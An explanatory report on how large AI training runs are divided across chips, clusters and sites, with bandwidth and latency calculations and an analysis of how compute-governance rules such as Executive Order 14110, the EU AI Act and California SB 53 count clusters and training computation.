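# Distributed Computing Clusters and the Oversight of AI: Parallel Training, Caching and Data Transfer Between Sites

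## How a large AI computation is divided among machines

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on hardware that can fill buildings. A developer trains such a model by passing a very large amount of text through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No single chip can do this, so engineers spread the work over thousands of chips, sometimes in more than one data centre. Governments and researchers have looked to the same hardware as a way to oversee AI, because they can learn something about who is building what from where the chips are and what they are doing. How well that works depends a good deal on how the engineers have divided the computation.

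Large AI computations are divided among machines because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for both limits. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 200 gigabytes to store, and training it needs four to ten times that much memory, which is more than any one chip holds. One chip would also need over three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by present standards, on a trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that software splits text into).

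### Machines and the links between them

The chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are GPUs, which descend from graphics chips; Google's TPUs are another kind. A node is one machine, or a small group of machines, that works as a unit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives eight GPUs as the typical number per node, but nodes are growing. The chip designer NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin rack so closely that software can treat the rack as one large accelerator. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production. Many nodes on a fast network make a cluster, and a site is one physical location with one or more clusters.

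Links get slower at every step outward. Each GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second within the Vera Rubin rack, but only 0.2 terabytes (1.6 terabits) per second between racks, a ninth as much. NVIDIA lists the first figure as 3.6 terabytes because it counts both directions. Gilad Shainer, who heads networking at NVIDIA, gave a similar ratio of ten to one in Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner*.

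Bandwidth between sites varies with how much optical fibre the owner has laid, and all the machines at a site share it. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 terabits per second, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. That equals the combined bandwidth of the links from 125 Rubin GPUs, fewer than two racks, to other racks. A typical home upload speed is 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and one Rubin GPU's link to other racks is more than 25,000 times faster.

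All these figures are for bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. They don't include latency, the delay before the data begins to arrive. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* puts the delay for light in fibre at five microseconds per kilometre. If a machine sends 256 megabytes to another 4,800 kilometres away over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, the first bit arrives after 24 milliseconds and the rest takes another 205. Adding fibre to get ten times the bandwidth would cut the 205 milliseconds to about 20, but the initial 24-millisecond delay would shrink only if the machines were moved closer together.

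Network delay inside a data centre is very short. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) gives 1 to 50 microseconds as the usual range for production clusters, with bandwidths of 200 to 800 gigabits per second. The same study varied both delay and bandwidth for two training jobs while holding the chips' speed fixed. Training a Llama model on 128 GPUs slowed markedly when bandwidth fell, while training a Grok model on 4,096 GPUs was barely affected. The network speed that large-scale training needs therefore depends on the model and on how engineers have divided it.

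### One training step

Training repeats one step many times, about 235,000 times for the large Chinese model DeepSeek v3, by Epoch AI's calculation. A model of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes the result (the activations) to the next layer. In the forward pass, the text goes up through the stack and the model predicts each next token. Software then compares the predictions with the real text and works back down the layers to compute gradients. A gradient measures how the error would change if one parameter changed slightly. Each step processes a batch of one million to ten million tokens, usually too many to hold in memory at once, so each machine processes its share in portions and adds up the gradients. The parameters change only at the end of the batch, and then the next step starts.

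In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a full copy of the model and computes gradients from a different share of the batch. If each machine adjusted its copy using only its own gradients, the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with many models, each with only a fraction of the training, instead of one. The machines therefore pool their gradients, an exchange called synchronisation, and all make the same adjustment. In the worked example of Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs train a model with 128 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Each GPU reads 65,536 tokens, and then all eight combine 256 megabytes of gradients, two bytes for every parameter.

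The exchange has a neat piece of arithmetic behind it. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, *p* machines cut the gradients into *p* chunks and pass them round in a circle, once to add them up and once more to hand out the totals. If the gradients take up *M* bytes, each machine sends

2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

bytes, or 448 megabytes in the example. However many machines join, this never goes above 2*M*. What does keep growing is the number of rounds, 2(*p* − 1), and each round costs at least one delay. With 1,024 machines that makes 2,046 rounds. A tree-shaped exchange gets by with about 20, though it tends to use the links less evenly when there is a lot of data to move.

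No machine can start the next step until the exchange is over, so a few slow machines can hold up the entire job. Newer algorithms let the copies run for many steps between exchanges, with some loss of quality.

### Four ways to cut

Using full copies of the model is only one way to divide the work. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) identify four ways and argue that no others are possible for the bulk of a model's arithmetic. Nearly all of that arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Engineers can divide a single multiplication by splitting either the data or the grid of parameters. The only other approach is to give different multiplications to different chips, either by assigning them successive layers or by dividing the multiplications that run side by side within a layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat splitting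 one long text among several chips as a variant of splitting the data.

The table lists the four forms. The sizes come from Avesani and colleagues' GPT-2 example, again on eight GPUs, and the row on experts is based on *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025).

| Form | What each machine holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model, and a share of the text | Gradients, 256 MB | Once per update |
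| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Activations up and their gradients back, 50 MB each way, to its neighbours only | Once each way per portion of text |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, 50 MB | Four times per layer; every 1.5 ms in the forward pass |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts" in each layer | The activations of tokens that need an expert elsewhere | Before and after each expert layer |

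Tensor parallelism is the most demanding method, more because of latency than volume. The example model has 12 layers, which require 48 exchanges for each portion of text, against 108 milliseconds of computing. If the slices were 4,800 kilometres apart, fibre delay alone would add 24 milliseconds per exchange, or more than a second in total. The machines would be idle over nine-tenths of the time, whatever the bandwidth. Wiring matters even inside one server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the penalty at ten to thirty times when eight GPUs communicate over ordinary server connections instead of dedicated links.

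Pipeline parallelism puts less load on the network, but each stage has to wait for the previous one to finish. Engineers feed the batch through in small portions to keep all the stages busy. In a simple schedule with *n* stages and *m* portions, each machine is idle for (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + *m*) of the time. With eight stages, that is seven-eighths of the time if the batch is undivided and 18 percent if it is split into 32 portions. More complex schedules remove almost all of the idle time but use more memory.

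Whether pipeline or data parallelism moves more data depends on the size of the model. According to the formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each extra copy in data parallelism adds traffic in proportion to the number of parameters. Each extra pipeline stage adds traffic in proportion to the number of tokens in the batch times the width of the model, which is how many numbers represent one token. By these formulas, the pipeline moves about three times as much data as data parallelism in the small GPT-2 example. It moves less than a fifth as much for a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 3.2 million tokens in a batch and a width of around ten thousand. However, the pipeline has to transfer data as work passes from stage to stage, while data parallelism can wait until the end of the batch to send gradients.

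Expert parallelism applies only to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters (experts) and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. *Piper* (2026) describes the two exchanges this requires, a dispatch that carries tokens to their experts and a combine that brings the results back. The amount of data that passes between particular machines depends on the text, so the traffic comes in bursts that are hard to plan for. It is still often lighter than the traffic from tensor parallelism. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that when a layer's experts sit on only a few GPUs, the volume is at most that of tensor parallelism.

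Fully sharded data parallelism, which *ZipCCL* (2026) summarises, is a hybrid in which each machine stores only a fraction of the model and fetches the rest when a calculation needs it. Large training runs generally nest several forms of parallelism. They use tensor parallelism within each node, pipeline parallelism across nearby nodes, and data parallelism across the resulting groups. Epoch AI applied the same logic when it sketched a training run over 23 sites, using data parallelism between the sites and keeping the forms that need more communication within each.

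### Answering requests

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, many tokens at a time. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The machine stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens already processed so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. This store is called the KV cache.

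Engineers divide inference among chips with the same methods they use for training. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) compared several arrangements and found that pipeline parallelism sent the least data. When answers grew from 128 to 512 tokens, traffic rose only about two and a half times, because the traffic from processing the prompt stayed the same. The KV cache adds another kind of traffic. NVIDIA now sells storage that lets a group of machines share these caches, so one machine may use what another computed from a user's text.

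### Why overseers look at hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued for overseeing AI through its computing hardware, or "compute". The other technical ingredients, data and algorithms, are information that anyone can copy once it is published, whereas a chip is a physical object. While one user occupies it nobody else can, and whoever has possession can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips and look up each one's speed in operations per second. Training at the largest scale also takes large buildings with large power supplies, and the paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. The supply chain is also narrow. At the time, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines from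 a single manufacturer, ASML.

Sastry and colleagues caution that this works better for training a model than for using one. One copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, and finding every copy would be extremely difficult.

Someone who follows the hardware wants to learn who is computing, where, how much, and for what purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on the companies that rent out computing power, treats three of these as technical tasks for the provider: checking the customer's identity, accounting for the compute and classifying the workload. The location determines whose law applies and where an inspector would go. The amount matters because some rules take effect only above a set number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power consumption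 can be used to estimate this amount roughly from outside.

Dividing a computation among machines makes no difference to oversight as long as the machines are in one building and have one owner. Oversight is harder when the work is spread across sites or owners. A customer refused by one provider can split the work among several, each of which sees only its own part. It also becomes harder to tell what the computation is for. Training traffic inside a cluster is regular, with short bursts at every exchange, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that software for recognising training works less well when the work is spread over several providers.

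### One coordinator or many contributors

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain that policy discussions confuse two different ways of spreading work over many places. They classify training runs by the number of places and the number of parties supplying machines. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained in one place on one party's machines. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several data centres but controlled the whole run, which they call distributed training. INTELLECT-1, a project of the startup Prime Intellect, used machines from many contributors over the internet, which they call decentralised training. They give no example of the fourth combination, in which many parties have their machines in one place.

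Kryś and colleagues' formal definition of decentralised training is stricter than their example, because it requires that no central entity coordinate the work. They also say that no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote. This matters for oversight because a project with many contributors and one organiser still has someone an overseer can contact.

Other writers use these terms differently. "Distributed training" used to mean training on more than one chip, which now covers every large model, so "multi-site training" is a safer name for the kind with one coordinator. "Decentralised" varies even more in meaning. Epoch AI used it in the title of its 23-site sketch, which concerns a single company, and later applied it to volunteers pooling machines over the internet, while noting the difference. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*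 uses it to mean splitting a job across "multiple servers or data centers". "Cluster" varies less, but Sastry and colleagues use it for any amount of compute that works as one system, however far apart the parts are.

Two claims about decentralised training can seem to conflict because they use the term differently. Transformer reports the view of two compute governance researchers that fears about decentralised training are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough hardware, even counting all their sites together, to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI warns that many proposals for regulating AI depend on decentralised training staying far behind those models. Both may well be right, since the researchers are discussing multi-site training by large companies and Epoch AI is discussing training by strangers on the internet.

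## Rules that depend on where machines stand and how they are linked

Rules for large AI computations define "large" in two ways. Some set a limit on the cluster, which they define partly by where its machines are and how fast the links between them run. Others set a limit on the total arithmetic used to train a model. A company that spreads one training run over three sites can fall outside the first kind of rule, but this doesn't change the total arithmetic counted under the second.

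Legal texts show what their drafters believed about large-scale training, though not whether such a run would work. The American definition of a cluster is specific enough to reveal much about those beliefs.

### The cluster in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, in October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively"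 means that two machines count as connected even if data passes through other machines on the way.

That capacity takes about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the company's leading AI accelerator at the time, if each performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It takes half as many counting 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast. At half its peak speed, a cluster with that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in 23 days, enough to train a model beyond any then in use.

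The conditions on location and link speed reflect how developers trained the largest models at the time, in one place and on fast networks. The speed floor of 100 gigabits per second is at most half of what production clusters usually have, so practically any purpose-built cluster met it, and it probably served mainly to exclude loose collections of ordinary servers. The location condition mattered more, because a company with two data centres, each half the reportable size, had no cluster to report, however closely the two worked together.

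The order's second test would still have covered such a company. It required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, regardless of where the training took place. But a third provision, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, combined the two tests. Until the department decided otherwise, a customer's model counted as large only if the customer trained it with more than 10^26 operations *and* on a single-site cluster of the defined size. The provision would not have covered a foreign customer who trained the same model at two data centres. The drafters may have thought nobody could perform 10^26 operations without such a cluster, or they may simply have reused the definition from a few paragraphs earlier.

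In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule that changed the definition (Federal Register, 2024). It raised the link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the words about co-location. It also told owners to calculate capacity "without sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its input, which doubles its advertised speed. Training runs above 10^26 operations remained reportable. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits.

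The Bureau gave no reason for the new link speed or for dropping co-location. The higher speed leaves out more clusters, while dropping co-location could bring in groups of buildings. How far it would have done so is unclear, because the introduction to the proposal described machines connected by "networking" of over 300 gigabits per second, but the text of the regulation had "data center networking". Two buildings joined by a private fibre line might meet the first wording but not the second.

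The question never came up in practice. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (note in the U.S. Code), before the proposal had become a final rule. The cluster definition has had no legal force since then. A further order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

### Counting the whole of training

The EU's AI Act has no cluster test. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore counts as a model with systemic risk, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These rules apply wherever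 the chips and the company are located, as long as the company offers the model in the EU. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law has no condition on location or link speed either. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue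 above $500 million.

Both laws are in force. The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment postponed parts of the AI Act, but the delays listed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) concern high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, also shows enforcement starting on schedule.

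California is considering going further. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches. The state released its next steps on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting state laws, including California's.

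### What goes into the total

A threshold on total computation is only as clear as the method for counting it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed instructions. They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

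Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. The Commission describes two. The hardware method starts from the chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training computation, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip and *U* the average share of that peak the run achieved. If the run uses several types of chip, the provider takes a weighted average for *H*. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At half the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that makes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

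The other method starts from the model, and for many large language models it comes down to

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and four on the way back. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 3.7 × 10^23.

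Neither formula includes location. The guidelines have no separate rule for multi-site training and don't need one, because a chip at a second site counts toward *N* like any other. The general instruction is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular everything that goes directly into changing its parameters.

The rule explicitly covers models built by merging or averaging the parameters of other models, and it counts the computation used to train each of them. If three sites each trained a copy of a model and the developer then averaged the copies, the total would include the computation from all three. If a developer starts from the parameters of an existing model, the computation used to train that model also counts.

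Whether repeated work counts depends on why the machines repeat it. Training on the same text again counts in full. In one of the Commission's examples, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the calculation uses all 10 trillion. To save memory, engineers often have the machines discard activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and recompute them during the backward pass. This recomputation does not count. Doing it for the whole model adds about a third to the arithmetic the chips perform, and a provider may exclude all of that extra arithmetic. Someone using the hardware method has to subtract it, because the chips' measured activity includes the recomputation.

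The computation used to generate training data with a model counts if the data is not public, even when the developer discards some of that data. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Generating publicly accessible data doesn't count, nor do tests of the finished model or failed experiments that taught only the researchers something. The Commission also excludes the training of a parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general instruction, because the parent's training contributes to what the new model can do.

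The guidelines don't mention caching, which can occur when a model generates training data, because a machine may reuse stored results for a prompt it has already processed. Under the hardware method, skipped calculations add nothing to the total because they take no chip time. The other method could still count them if the provider estimates the work from the length of the text.

Because of the 30 percent margin, a provider that honestly estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU limit, may have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. Providers must make their estimate before the main training run begins, because they allocate the chips in advance, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that the model will exceed the limit. A rule about totals can therefore give a regulator some warning before a model exists, an advantage usually cited in favor of cluster rules.

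### One run at three sites

Suppose a company trains one model for 50 days at three sites, each with 40,000 H100s, and the chips average half of their peak speed. (Whether they could keep that up across three sites is a matter of bandwidth and software.) Each site has a peak capacity of

40,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19

operations per second, well under 10^20. Counting 8-bit operations would double the figure, and it would still be under. Over 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds, each site performs

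40,000 × 4.32 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 8.5 × 10^25

operations, and the three together about 2.6 × 10^26. The run passes the EU threshold on its second day and the Californian one on its twentieth.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Peak speed in one data centre, limit 10^20 per second | Outside: 4.0 × 10^19 at each site |
| Order 14110, models (revoked) | Operations in training, limit 10^26 | Inside: 2.6 × 10^26 |
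| Order 14110, foreign cloud customers (revoked) | Operations in training, on a single-site cluster above the limit | Outside: no such cluster |
| 2024 proposal, clusters | Peak speed of machines linked at over 300 Gbit/s, limit 10^20 per second | Inside only if the lines between sites count as "data center networking": 1.2 × 10^20 |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training computation, limit 10^25 | Inside |
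| California SB 53 | Cumulative training computation, limit 10^26 | Inside |

If all 120,000 chips were in one building, the run would be within all these limits, even though the model would be the same.

Counting the total is the better definition in this example, but it relies on the developer, whose records are the only place the total exists. A rule about clusters can rely on an inspector, who can find a building full of chips. If the three sites belonged to three cloud companies, each would see 8.5 × 10^25 operations, less than the Californian threshold, and none would know the sum, even if each had checked the customer's identity. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, examines both methods of estimation. It also covers the harder problem of verification, which its abstract divides into checking runs that a developer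 has declared and finding those it hasn't. The EU and Californian rules can handle an honest developer with three sites, but a dishonest one may be easier to miss than if it had needed a single enormous building. This is one reason why limits on clusters keep appearing in policy proposals, including a draft treaty with a far lower limit.

### Supercomputers and MTOPS

The American government had already learned that the effect of a limit on computers depends on what counts as one computer. In the 1990s, export officials rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence for sales above a certain figure. From 1996, the limit for a group of countries that included China and Russia was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Officials applied these limits to each computer separately.

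By then researchers had found a cheap alternative to buying a large computer. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, linked 16 ordinary PC processors with Ethernet, the standard office network, and ran scientific programs on them as if they were a single machine. They called it Beowulf, and laboratories around the world built their own. Commodity processors were also getting faster every year, so the government had to keep raising the limit to avoid controlling everyday business machines. By August 2000 the limit was 28,000 MTOPS.

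In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (now the Government Accountability Office), published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. It concluded that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from linking many weaker, uncontrolled computers to exceed the performance limits. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. A month later the government raised the limit again, to 85,000 MTOPS, and in 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the measure.

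This is solid evidence for the fairly narrow point that a limit on one unit of hardware stops working when buyers can get enough smaller units and link them. Executive Order 14110 avoided this mistake by counting all the linked machines in a data centre together, but it left the same gap between data centres.

The comparison mostly ends there. Anyone could buy the parts for a Beowulf cluster in a shop, whereas the accelerators for a large AI model cost tens of thousands of dollars each, come from a handful of companies, and are themselves subject to export controls. The linked machines of the 1990s also usually stood in the same room, so their success doesn't show whether a training run can tolerate the delay between two cities.

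### The chip-to-chip limit and the H800

A later export rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security in October 2022, used link speed directly. It restricted sales to China of chips that both exceeded a certain processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Much like the cluster definition a year later, the rule was based on the idea that a fast chip with slow links should be of limited use for training a large model.

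NVIDIA responded with versions for the Chinese market that had slower links, replacing the A100 with the A800 and the H100 with the H800. Both new chips exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100, but they did AI calculations as fast as the originals. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the transfer rate as a criterion and limited only processing performance, both in total and relative to chip area. The H800 now needed a licence too, but Chinese companies had already had months to buy it.

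One of them was DeepSeek, which trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours and describes how the engineers coped with the links. They avoided tensor parallelism, the method that needs the most frequent exchanges. They cut the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread its experts over eight nodes, but sent each token to at most four of those nodes. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for communication, and scheduled the work so that most transfers happened while the chips were calculating.

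Slower links did not prevent DeepSeek from training a very good model. They did reduce efficiency, as the 20 processing units show, but the overall loss is unknown because DeepSeek reported no comparison with unrestricted chips, and its engineers would have wanted to save on communication in any case. The case undermines the idea that a rule can rely on a fixed link speed, because engineers can change how they divide the work faster than a government can change a rule.

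DeepSeek-V3 was trained over fast links, so it does not prove that link speed, and therefore distance, no longer matters. The H800's reduced rate is still 1,600 gigabits per second in each direction, 16 times the speed in the order's cluster definition, over less than about a metre inside a server. The rule did not restrict the network between servers, where DeepSeek used an ordinary fast one at 400 gigabits per second, and latency was hardly a factor.

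The run was also small by the standards of these laws. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's formula. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The 2,048 chips had about a fiftieth of the capacity in the order's cluster definition, counting 16-bit operations, so they would have fallen outside it whether they were in one building or three.

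## Calculations of what bandwidth and distance permit

Engineers can estimate whether a link will support a training run before anyone lays a cable. One synchronisation takes roughly

*T* = *V* / *B* + *d* × 5 microseconds

where *V* is the data each link must carry, in bits, *B* is the bandwidth in bits per second, and *d* is the length of fibre the data travels, in kilometres. Whether *T* is acceptable depends on how long the machines compute between exchanges. A one-minute exchange hardly matters after an hour of work, but it would ruin a run that synchronises every second.

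In ordinary data parallelism, *V* is almost two values per parameter, usually at 16 or 32 bits each.

### A large model over a home connection

Epoch AI worked this out for DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per value, one synchronisation takes

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or 8.3 days. The delay in the fibre is a few hundredths of a second even across a continent, so it makes no difference. At that rate, the model's 235,000 or so updates would take 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. Recruiting more volunteers would not help, because each of them would still have to send two values for every parameter.

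Newer models would take even longer. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of at most 94.4 million tokens. That requires at least 350,000 updates, which at almost 20 days each would take about 19,000 years. DeepSeek reduced most gradients to 16 bits before sending them, which would cut the total to about 9,500 years.

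The same arithmetic gives the largest model a connection can synchronise in a given time. Epoch AI puts the limit for a home connection at about 600 million parameters if each synchronisation can take up to ten minutes. A business line with 10 gigabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds could synchronise a model of nearly that size in one second.

The figure of 5,000 years applies if the machines exchange full gradients after every batch. If they synchronised once every 500 batches and sent four bits per value instead of 32, the time would fall by a factor of 4,000, to about 16 months. This arithmetic can't show whether the model would still learn as well. Sending fewer bits helps on fast links too. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link and found that sending five bits per value instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates.

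### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Epoch AI's second case concerns a company that has plenty of money but can't find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre near each one, all connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated fibre. The plants only represent spare power in their areas, and their owners may not be willing to supply it.

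Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or 3.7 million GPUs. Running for 100 days at 30 percent of their peak speed, the GPUs would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations, 5,000 times the EU threshold. Epoch AI assumed the company would use them to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, so each can take 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed 5 percent of that time, or roughly a quarter of a second, for synchronisation. Even if every chip sat idle during synchronisation, the run would take only five days longer.

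At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The sites send data both ways round the ring at once, so each direction of a link carries about one value per parameter instead of two. With links of 6 petabits per second, the formula gives

1.15 / 6 + 4,800 × 0.000005 ≈ 0.192 + 0.024 = 0.216 seconds.

The switches add 28 microseconds per site, less than a millisecond across all sites. Six petabits per second is as much as 30 MAREA cables carry, but the machines could handle that rate. The racks at the smallest site have network ports for 44 petabits per second, and the links to its two neighbours need 12 in total.

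The batch size matters most in this calculation, because the time available for each update is the length of the run multiplied by the batch size and divided by the total number of tokens. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but adding text beyond the critical batch size improves it little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, and Epoch AI extrapolated from their results to get a size of 1.1 billion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because one of the larger models in the study, with 3.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 100 billion tokens, a twenty-thousandth of what Epoch AI's model would need.

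Bergsma and colleagues also define the critical batch size as the one at which a model needs twice as much text to reach the same quality as it would with small batches. A developer willing to accept only 20 percent more text would have to use a batch a fifth of that size. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the extra text to the distance between sites, which seems fair, since a developer with 3.7 million GPUs on a single campus would want huge batches too.

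The table shows how other batch sizes would affect the 100-day run, if the links stay the same and no communication overlaps with computing.

| Tokens per batch | Where the figure comes from | Computing time per batch | Time added by synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | Epoch AI's extrapolation | 4.8 s | 5% |
| 735 million | DeepSeek-V4's largest batch, scaled up by the square-root rule | 3.2 s | 7% |
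| 220 million | 20 percent more text instead of 100 | 0.95 s | 23% |
| 94.4 million | DeepSeek-V4's largest batch, unchanged | 0.41 s | 53% |
| 4 million | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's usual assumption | 0.017 s | 1,250% |

With batches the size of DeepSeek-V4's, a 100-day run would take 153 days, which is expensive but possible. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run would be unworkable at any bandwidth, because the 24-millisecond delay in the fibre is longer than the time needed to compute each batch. Batch size also explains most of an apparent conflict between two calculations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph concluded that moving data starts to slow training seriously at about 10^28 FLOP, even without long distances, whereas Epoch AI's design is for a run five times that size. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also said that much larger batches would permit much larger runs, and DeepSeek now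 uses batches more than 20 times the size they assumed.

It is uncertain how far the square-root rule holds. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during the training of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that it rose quickly at first and then levelled off. This is a reason to be cautious about the 1.1 billion figure, though it doesn't refute the rule, which compares runs of different lengths.

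The result also depends on the model's ratio of total to active parameters. The sites have to exchange gradients for all the parameters, but only the active ones take computing time. The ratio is 18 for Epoch AI's model and about 33 for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. At DeepSeek's ratio, the hypothetical model would have about 130 trillion parameters, and synchronisation would add 8 percent instead of 5.

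### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimated that burying cable would cost about $53,000 per kilometre. One pair of fibres can carry 51.2 terabits per second, so each link would need about 120 pairs, but the glass and casing add only $6,700 per kilometre. The whole ring would cost about $290 million, and switches for the 23 sites would bring the total to $410 million. That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

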